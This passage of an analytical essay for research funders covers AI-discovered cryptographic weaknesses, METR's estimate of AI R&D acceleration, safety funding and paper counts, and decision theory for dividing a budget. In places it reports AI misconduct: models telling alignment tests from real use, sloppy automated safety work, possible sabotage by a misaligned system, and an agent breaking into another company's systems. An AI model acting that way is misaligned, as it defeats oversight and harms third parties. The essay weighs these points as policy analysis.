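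Anthropic shared the results with outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before it published them. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group [CIRG], 2026) explains that the main result is a new quantum attack on "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes them efficient. The attack means that if designers enlarged one dimension of these systems, security would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. The American standards keep that dimension fixed at 256 and add security in another way. Against their smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than known methods need. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) likewise reports that the findings weaken the mathematics only slightly.

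Other results in the set strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit. So the same work gave attackers an idea and showed defenders which alternatives look safer. CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon. It advises users to keep moving to the new standards, because breaking the older systems in use today would take a far smaller quantum computer, and it wants standards bodies to approve more systems with different designs. It also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how hard they tried to break them, since a failed attack is useful evidence only if others hear about it.

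The companies handled a separate set of discoveries differently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They reported these to the American government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new standards.

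The earlier formula explains the difference. Publishing an attack that nobody can yet carry out does defenders almost no harm and gives them years to respond, whereas publishing a usable attack on current systems would put them in danger immediately, before they had time to replace their software. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, who know exactly what is wrong, do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. They are revealing that the weaknesses exist but not how they work, in the hope of hurrying defenders without helping attackers.

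Under this compromise, outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are, and attackers now know that there is something to find. One can also question whether the companies should have looked for weaknesses at all. They answer that early discovery gives defenders time, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is convincing if adversaries are close behind. But if they are several years behind, the research may lead to an earlier attack, for example through a leak, and the public can't tell which is true.

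The damage was limited because others had long before developed replacement standards that rely on different mathematics. A funder who wants to invest in protection could likewise pay for a replacement before anyone knows that the original is broken.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

How soon all of this becomes pressing depends on how fast AI improves. The best recent evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

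*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

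Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from using more computing power and partly from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast as before.

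Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing for experiments. If output depends on the square root of each, tripling output with the same computing takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that the labour needed is four to nine times as much at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten times now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put the boost at about 12 times.

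Cotra thinks the process could feed on itself, and that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. In the same simple model, going four times as fast as the old pace would require algorithms to contribute seven units, which takes 49 times the original labour. AI could supply that much labour far more easily than hiring could, but a shortage of computing for experiments, or of good ideas, could still slow things down. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects the acceleration to continue and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

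The redactions are the main reason for caution. METR could publish its conclusions but not most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic thought that evidence could help other developers go faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. This independence makes METR's judgement more credible than a company's own, but outsiders cannot repeat its work.

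A funder also shouldn't count on a timely warning from the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's finding is about "well-specified tasks", so it supports leaving more programming, mathematics and computer-based screening to future AI. It gives much less evidence about when a treatment will reach patients, so it is a weak reason to give up on the 2034 project.

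### Whether AI can do the safety research too

If developers are moving twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long. In the earlier example, where launch was fixed at five years away, safety research cut the risk from 50% to 30%. If AI halves the time to launch and safety research continues at its old pace, the risk at launch is 39%. If AI also doubles the pace of safety research, the risk is again 30%, and if it triples that pace, the risk is 24%. The acceleration therefore reduces risk only if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up AI development.

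There are good reasons to hope for that. So few people work on alignment and control that extra labour could make a large difference. Much of their work consists of writing software and running experiments, which AI already does well. If their labour became ten times as productive, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic's staff, the field would gain the equivalent of thousands of researchers without recruiting or training them.

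The main reason for doubt is that developers can measure gains in ability with tests, while gains in safety are much harder to check. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a secondhand account, describes AI completing many months of easily checked software work, but skipping steps and making poor decisions when used to try to automate safety research. This evidence is thin, and newer models have probably overtaken the ones it describes. Safety work would still be hard to check even if models' judgement improved, and harder if a misaligned system had a reason to do the work badly. Recent models are also better at telling alignment tests from ability tests, often because the setting looks fake.

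The formula for partial speed-ups used earlier for drug development also shows how much checking can slow safety research. Suppose people spend 30% of a safety project's time checking results, and AI makes the rest ten times as fast. The project then goes 2.7 times as fast and stays ahead of developers who have doubled their pace. If checking takes 60% of the time, the project goes only 1.6 times as fast and falls behind.

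Research that makes checking faster or more reliable is therefore a poor choice to postpone. For example, people could plant known flaws in AI systems and see how many an automated researcher finds and reports honestly. They need such methods before they rely on automated safety research, because an untrustworthy system's assessment of itself can't be relied on. Large experiments with clear scores are easier to postpone, because AI will soon run them more cheaply. A funder could save part of the budget to pay for the computing. Independent researchers will also need permission to use the most capable models, which companies may keep to themselves, so it makes sense to negotiate access before the work depends on it.

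## How hopes and fears steer research today

A funder who has identified urgent research still needs to know how much of it others already fund. Hopes and fears about AI have redirected a great deal of money and many careers in the past few years, and a new grant adds most in areas where money and researchers are still scarce.

### Safety's share of research papers

Researchers used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. Based on the title and abstract, the model assigned each paper to AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Safety here means work on misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced systems, so a paper on biased hiring software belongs under ethics and fairness.

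| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The model labelled only 9 papers as safety in 2019, so it mislabelled at most about 1 in 300 ordinary papers that year, and a constant error rate that low can't explain this rise. A change in vocabulary might explain part of it, because the boundary between safety and reliability is fuzzy, and researchers have a reason to describe the same work as safety once safety attracts money.

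Most of the growth in safety papers has come from outside known safety organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of these groups. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did. Safety has become an ordinary academic subject, which helps it grow but gives dedicated funders less influence over what people study.

The papers cluster in a few areas. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, and training methods for alignment account for another 457. Only 55 papers test models for dangerous capabilities. Nine concern control, or ways to prevent harm even from a misaligned system, and three concern biological risks. These counts somewhat understate the work done in the neglected areas, because many safety researchers publish in reports and blog posts instead of at conferences.

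### Safety funding beside the rest

Public statements by the main philanthropic funders suggest that they will give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from about $540 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, accounts for about $1 billion of the 2026 total. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, accounts for about $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation for about $250 million. These figures are rough, since Longview's is double its total for the first six months and the overall total counts some money twice because funders also give to each other.

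Three organisations provide about nine-tenths of the money for independent safety research, so the beliefs of a few dozen people largely determine what those researchers can do. If those people all overlook the same thing, a small outside funder could be unusually useful.

Philanthropic safety funding, at $1.8 billion, would be less than 1% of AI companies' spending even if they spent only $200 billion a year of the hundreds of billions they have assembled. It is also less than 1% of the $310 billion a year that Jones recommends for the United States. But the $1.8 billion excludes safety spending by governments and the companies themselves.

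Some of that other support is hard to add up because it comes in different forms. The British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, but credits pay only for experiments, not for the people who design them. Cash from industry can be much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share a little over $5 million.

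### One foundation that funds both outcomes

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, funds research on both the outcomes people hope for from AI and those they fear. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026) that he expected the foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, communities and "AI resilience", its term for protection against new dangers from AI. Part of that money counts towards an earlier $25 billion pledge for curing diseases and AI resilience.

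The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away only about $41 million that year. Nearly all of this seems to have gone to community groups, since Fortune (2026) reports that they received $40.5 million in grants in December.

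Giving has since grown quickly. The foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report. It has therefore reached its March target early in grants approved, but not in grants paid.

The OpenAI Foundation's announcements show where much of the money is going. *AI for Alzheimer's* (Trefethen) describes the first medical grants, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the second set. *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba) gives the figure for resilience. The Lifeboat Foundation's repost of an interview by the newsletter Sources gives the sum for economic research, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) covers the grants to local nonprofits.

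| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Alzheimer's research at six institutions | Over $100 million |
| Public datasets for the life sciences | Over $125 million |
| AI resilience | Over $130 million |
| Research on jobs and "economic futures" | $250 million |
| 163 community nonprofits | $50 million |

Medicine has received about $225 million and resilience about $130 million. But only $655 million is accounted for, and resilience would be the larger programme if it received most of the other $345 million. The resilience money also covers more than catastrophes. Zaremba lists engineered pandemics, attacks on critical computer systems, control of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, so some of the money may fund research on how chatbots affect teenagers.

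The medical grants fit the earlier argument for work that future AI will need but can't speed up. One grant described by Mahajan and Trefethen goes to the University of North Carolina, whose researchers will measure which targets appear on the surface of cells from hundreds of tumours. Designers of personalised cancer vaccines currently have to predict those targets from genetic sequences. Another grant will fund a test of whether a nonprofit can acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, so that other teams don't repeat the same mistakes. The Alzheimer's programme includes a search for early signs of the disease. Using these signs in trials might shorten the slowest stage of drug development.

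The foundation has a conflict of interest that better grants can't remove. A 1% fall in the value of its OpenAI stake would cost it about $1.7 billion, more than it planned to give away in the year. It has little financial reason to pay for research that might slow OpenAI down, such as work on how governments could enforce a pause in AI development. Funders without shares in an AI company are better placed to support that work.

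### What specialists want more of

In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential security asked attendees whether people working on such risks should put more or less effort into various problems. Fifty-nine leaders and thinkers in the field agreed to have their answers published. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average was +0.78 for people using AI to seize power, +0.51 for improving the futures in which humanity survives, which MacAskill calls Flourishing, and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI.

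That last figure is surprising from people whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%. Most of the support for doing less came from those who expected human-level AI after 2032. When asked to pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, attendees most often chose advocacy and policy, and only 15% chose technical safety research.

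One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them essays promoting some of those views, and then reported their agreement as the field's opinion. The critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the group was selected but said that many people probably answered before reading the essays, and that attendees' votes soon decided which essays were prominent.

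The critic's other objection casts more doubt on the −0.14. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed total budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another, while others may have felt free to ask for more of everything. An average across both groups is hard to interpret. The survey is better evidence that these specialists think AI-assisted coups are neglected than that they think misalignment is overfunded.

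O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about technical research in much finer detail. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas, and 53 took part. For each area they knew, the experts said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements. One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score for "promise":

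| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Access control for AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

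The exact ranking means little, because only three experts rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to sixth place. The broader pattern is more reliable. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities, and the experts agreed most closely on areas involving evaluation or monitoring. Yet only 55 of the 2,328 conference papers fall under dangerous-capability tests and 53 under monitoring. Even if most of this work doesn't appear at conferences, a funder has reason to consider these two areas first.

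A low score isn't always a reason to refuse funding. Experts considered access control very important, for example, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes of two to five years for this and other security work, such as protecting the files that contain a trained model. A funder with $100 million might therefore choose differently from one with $10 million.

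The two surveys seem to disagree about technical research, perhaps because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy, so their experts couldn't prefer it. They also defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, so someone who cares only about extinction could rank the research areas quite differently.

### Who gains from promises and warnings

Sociologists of expectations study how people use forecasts to attract money and allies, whether or not the forecasts are accurate. Some forecasts help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace, and chip makers later planned their research to match. A warning can help prevent the disaster it predicts if people act on it, which makes the warning look foolish afterwards. Whether a forecast came true is therefore a poor measure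 of whether it deserved funding.

AI research has already been through one cycle of high hopes and disappointment. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that pioneers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think like people before long. When that didn't happen, most researchers turned to narrow practical problems and avoided human-level AI, partly because they feared losing what the computer scientist Nils Nilsson called "our respectability". The failed predictions therefore discouraged work on advanced AI, including work on its dangers, for reasons that had little to do with the size of those dangers.

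Baum also cites a 2007 study by Cynthia Selin of a similar split in nanotechnology, where most researchers wanted attention and funding to go to existing and near-term work rather than speculation about transformative machines. Scientists may reject a distant possibility to protect their field's reputation, or promote one because it brings in money, so neither reaction is good evidence of whether the possibility is real.

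People rarely face consequences when their promises fail. Nobody can check Amodei's promise to investors about cancer and Alzheimer's until the mid-2030s, long after the investors have bought their shares.

Developers can gain from fear as well. An editorial in *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute reproduces in part, argues that talk of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to own one, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Such talk also lets company executives decide who counts as an expert. Developers can also sell protection against the dangers people fear, as OpenAI's offer of $1 billion in support for cyberdefence illustrates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the offer includes OpenAI's own AI tools and followed a July incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into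 another company's systems during a test. The tools may well protect hospitals and power companies, and supplying them also brings OpenAI customers.

But using fear to sell AI is risky for companies, because fear has also led to lawsuits and demands for a halt, which they surely don't want. A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a claim is false, and disqualifying people for self-interest would exclude almost everyone who knows the subject. Safety organisations raise money by warning of catastrophe, and critics of those warnings often want funders to support research on the harms they study instead.

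Extinction warnings also seem to do little to win over the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in a paper on public communication about AI, report that such warnings haven't produced sustained public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or harm to mental health. If the warnings have influenced budgets, it was probably through a few donors, officials and executives.

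### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Many critics think the warnings do harm even when they are sincere. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the *Nature* editorial called them "fearmongering" and urged a discussion of actual risks instead. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a milder complaint. One pointed out that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

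Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the case in most detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and money for one problem isn't available for another. They fear that making extinction a global priority would take resources from work on surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. This priority could also lead to bad rules. For example, a ban on releasing models openly might help to contain a rogue AI, but it could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

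They compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. This is a good objection to arguments that assume infinite stakes. It doesn't affect the cost-benefit arguments of Jones or of Shulman and Thornley, who give human lives a finite value and use probabilities of around 1%.

Richards and colleagues think the probability is very low. AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so they expect clear warning signs before it could do without us. An economy that runs without people would certainly be hard to miss, but such signs give less protection against a system that can persuade or pay people to work for it. They would address this by investing in defences against manipulation by today's systems, which is useful, but a superintelligence might not use the same methods.

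Whether extinction research is a harmful distraction depends on how much money it takes from other work and how valuable that work is. Suppose a dollar spent on present harms does twice as much good as a dollar spent on preventing extinction. If 30 cents of each extinction dollar would otherwise have gone to present harms, and the rest to something of no social value, the spending still does more good than harm (1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4). If the share is 60 cents, the spending does more harm than good (1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2). Someone can therefore think present harms matter more and still welcome extinction research, provided that most of its money would not otherwise have gone to present harms.

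Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect public concern. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Each person saw five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate risks, five about AI's benefits, or none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

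The extinction headlines worked as intended. They raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The changes, compared with people who saw no headlines, were:

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
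|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the charge. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed significance, and it didn't reappear in the larger third study. Its published figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever headlines they had read.

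This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and almost no evidence about budgets. People can rate every problem highly, but a foundation that gives more money to one problem has less for the others. Laws and research grants also depend on a few officials and donors, who may react differently from the public.

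The conference papers could provide a better test, since the same classification covers ethics and fairness. Researchers could check whether fairness papers declined as safety papers increased. They would need to look at numbers as well as shares. The conferences now accept more than four times as many papers as in 2019, so the number of papers on a subject could double while its share fell by half.

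Some recent grants are evidence against the claim that worry about extinction has generally displaced present concerns. The OpenAI Foundation has announced more money for economic research than for all of AI resilience. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) offered $10 million for community projects on AI in education, work and the arts. These grants show that donors still fund present concerns, but they can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows what these funders would have given if extinction had never become a public issue.

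Both sides would also support some of the same research. Richards and colleagues want work on detecting manipulation by AI to continue, because it is useful now and might help against a more capable system later. Baum suggests making such work the priority, along with efforts to persuade more AI researchers to care about the social effects of what they build. He finds it ironic that the belief that all lives count equally leads some people to fight racial bias in sentencing and others to put future generations first. A funder can support the shared research without deciding who is right, but this won't end the disagreement, and some problems, such as controlling a system far more capable than people, have no close equivalent today.

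### Checks a funder can apply

Before awarding a grant, a funder can ask the applicant to write down what result, by what date, would show that the work had failed to deliver what it promised. One of the OpenAI Foundation's data grants includes such a test. OpenADMET will run competitions in which AI models predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug, and the organisers will compare the predictions with measurements the entrants haven't seen. A team that builds a monitor for AI agents could similarly state in advance what share of hidden misbehaviour the monitor should catch in next year's models.

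Funders can also ask what value a project would have if extinction and utopia were left out of the application. Better indoor air cleaning would reduce ordinary infections even if nobody ever engineered a virus. A project to control superintelligence might have no value without the risk of extinction. It could still deserve a grant, but the funder would know that the whole case depends on a disputed probability.

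Relabelling existing work as safety research is easier to detect than exaggeration, because a funder can compare a proposal with the group's work from three years ago. If only the introduction has changed, the grant may pay for work that would have happened anyway. The rising share of safety papers suggests that the temptation to relabel is growing.

Reviewers should include someone who loses nothing if the answer is no. METR's refusal to take payment for its evaluations is one model. A company's staff and shareholders should not be the only judges of a proposal about the dangers of its systems, and people who work on extinction should not be the only judges of a proposal about extinction.

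Finally, a funder can ask what the applicants will stop doing if they get the money. When skilled people are scarcer than funding, as many of the safety leaders at the February meeting believed, a grant often moves researchers from one subject to another. If a university takes two people off a study of AI's medical errors to staff a new safety project, the funder should weigh the loss of that study against the new project's expected benefits.

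## Dividing a research budget when the probabilities are disputed

Vetting every applicant doesn't tell a funder how to divide a budget between AI safety and medicine. Well-informed people put the risk of catastrophe from AI anywhere from about one in a thousand to one in five, and long discussion has hardly brought them closer. A funder can calculate expected value using any of these probabilities, but a vast enough outcome, good or bad, will outweigh everything else in the calculation, however unlikely it is.

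### When a tiny chance decides everything

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate the problem with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. Each later ticket gives ten times as many years as the one before, with a chance of working that is a thousandth lower. Every swap seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and dies that night.

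Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory gives up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize would be. A theory that avoids both must deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

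Maximizing expected value is reckless when there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. The same problem arises with harms, because someone who sets no limit on how bad suffering can be would accept a great deal of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of vastly more. If a funder ranked proposals this way, an applicant could beat every rival by describing a big enough utopia or hell.

The obvious remedy is to put a ceiling on value, but that makes a theory timid, which creates other problems. Suppose a lottery has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and it is changed so that 99 in every 100 winning tickets save 10,000 lives and the other saves 999. Almost everyone would call that an improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each greatly raising the larger number and lowering the smaller by one, the lottery has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves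 nobody. A timid theory can rank this below the original lottery, although every change made it better. A ceiling also makes the value of helping people here depend on how many happy lives there are in unreachable galaxies.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts recklessness as the lesser evil. In its main example, $2,000 either prevents one death from malaria for certain or pays for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd, but doubts that people's intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that is wrong 1 time in 100 as on evidence wrong 1 time in a million.

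Bradley Monton argues the opposite in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He says people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. According to Wilkinson, one of Monton's reasons is that a person lives only once and can't take enough gambles for the rare wins to make up for the losses. Wilkinson replies that in moral matters many people are gambling, so the rare wins make up for the losses across all of them. This reply works for thousands of separate medical projects, but less well for AI safety, because all the grants are bets on the same few systems and may all fail together.

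Ignoring small probabilities also makes decisions depend on how finely outcomes are described. A 5% risk of catastrophe could be divided into 5,000 detailed scenarios, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, and someone who ignored each scenario would ignore the whole risk. Beckstead and Thomas therefore describe a version that uses the chance of an outcome *at least* that bad, but they still reject it because it is timid.

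In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel favors setting formal decision theory aside when the values at stake become huge. That is a reasonable policy for a foundation, although someone has to judge when the theory no longer works.

### Why a risk of several per cent is different

A funder can take a 5% risk seriously without being reckless. Even a funder who ignored every probability below 1 in 10,000 would count it, and the stakes can be finite, as in the earlier calculations that valued a life at $10 million.

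The difficulty returns with individual grants, because one grant is far less likely to prevent a catastrophe than the catastrophe is to happen. On those earlier figures, a $1 billion safety grant pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 3.3 million, which many people would round down to zero. But if 10,000 grants each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point. If all 10,000 funders ignored their own contributions, that reduction would be lost. It makes more sense to ask whether the whole programme has a realistic chance of working, and then how much one more grant adds to that chance.

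This defence doesn't help an applicant who can't explain how the work would lower the risk, because the probability they put at "one in a million" is then actually unknown.

### Whether high risk makes prevention less valuable

More risk means more to prevent, so one might expect pessimists to have the strongest reasons to fund prevention. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that pessimism can weaken the case. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Then the expected value of the future is

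V = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later risks. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which covers this century and everything after it. The project is therefore worth f × r × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because when the risk is higher, the project removes more of it but the expected future is proportionally shorter.

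If later centuries are better than this one, pessimism does more damage to the case for prevention. The table gives Thorstad's values for removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one:

| How value grows | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

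Pessimists usually answer that the risk is high only for now. If it stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries, even without growth. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth 3 centuries. Thorstad doubts that the risk will drop so far. Greater international unity, for instance, would make governments care about more people, but the largest countries already contain over 15% of humanity, so unity alone could increase their concern only by a small factor.

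Thorstad leaves out the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself ends the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. People who expect this have a reason to think the period will be short. A funder who is unsure should average the values of the different futures, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 10% chance of the two-century case and a 90% chance that the risk never falls, the project is still worth about 16 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a related point by quoting Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to call humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely.

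Prevention can also be a good investment without being astronomically valuable. Ten billion people living through a century have a trillion years of life between them. On Thorstad's simplest assumptions, a $1 billion programme that removed 1 part in 10,000 of this century's risk would add 100 million of those years, at $10 each. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that its top malaria charity saves a year of life for about $100. Thorstad's argument therefore undermines the claim that safety research must do vastly more good per dollar than everything else. Whether it does more good than malaria nets depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

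### One budget, two possible worlds

Suppose a funder has to divide a budget between safety research and medical research without knowing whether AI is highly dangerous or an ordinary technology. The table shows how much good the whole budget would do in each case:

| All the money goes to | If risk is high | If AI is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 100 | 1 |
| Medical research | 10 | 12 |

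Medicine does slightly less good in the dangerous world because a catastrophe might cut its benefits short. Let p be the chance that the world is the dangerous kind, which is different from the chance of catastrophe. If the dangerous world has a 30% chance of catastrophe and the ordinary one has none, a p of 20% means an overall risk of 6%.

The expected values are

Safety: 100p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 99p

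Medicine: 10p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 2p

Spending on medicine and spending on safety have equal expected value when p is 11/101, or about 11%. If returns are constant, meaning that every dollar does as much good as the one before, the funder should put everything into medicine below that point and everything into safety above it. Two people who nearly agree, putting p at 10% and 12%, would then recommend opposite budgets.

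Returns are rarely constant. Karnofsky's rough guess for a field such as AI risk was that ten times the money would achieve about twice as much. A convenient way to model this is to assume logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of a field's money adds the same amount of good. If safety's share is s, the funder maximises

(1 + 99p) × ln s + (12 − 2p) × ln(1 − s)

The best split gives each field a share in proportion to its expected value:

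s = (1 + 99p) / (13 + 97p)

| Chance of high risk (p) | Safety's share, constant returns | Safety's share, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 14% |
| 5% | 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 0% | 48% |
| 20% | 100% | 64% |
| 50% | 100% | 82% |

If returns diminish, people who disagree moderately about p will disagree only moderately about how to divide the budget. The exact shape of the returns curve matters less. A curve that fits Karnofsky's guess gives safety research 27% of the budget when p is 5% and 70% when p is 20%.

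The formula divides all the money in the two fields, including what other people give. Suppose the funder has $100 million, others already give $80 million to safety and $20 million to medicine, and p is 20%. Safety should end up with $128 million of the combined $200 million, so the funder would give $48 million to safety and $52 million to medicine.

### Precaution and regret

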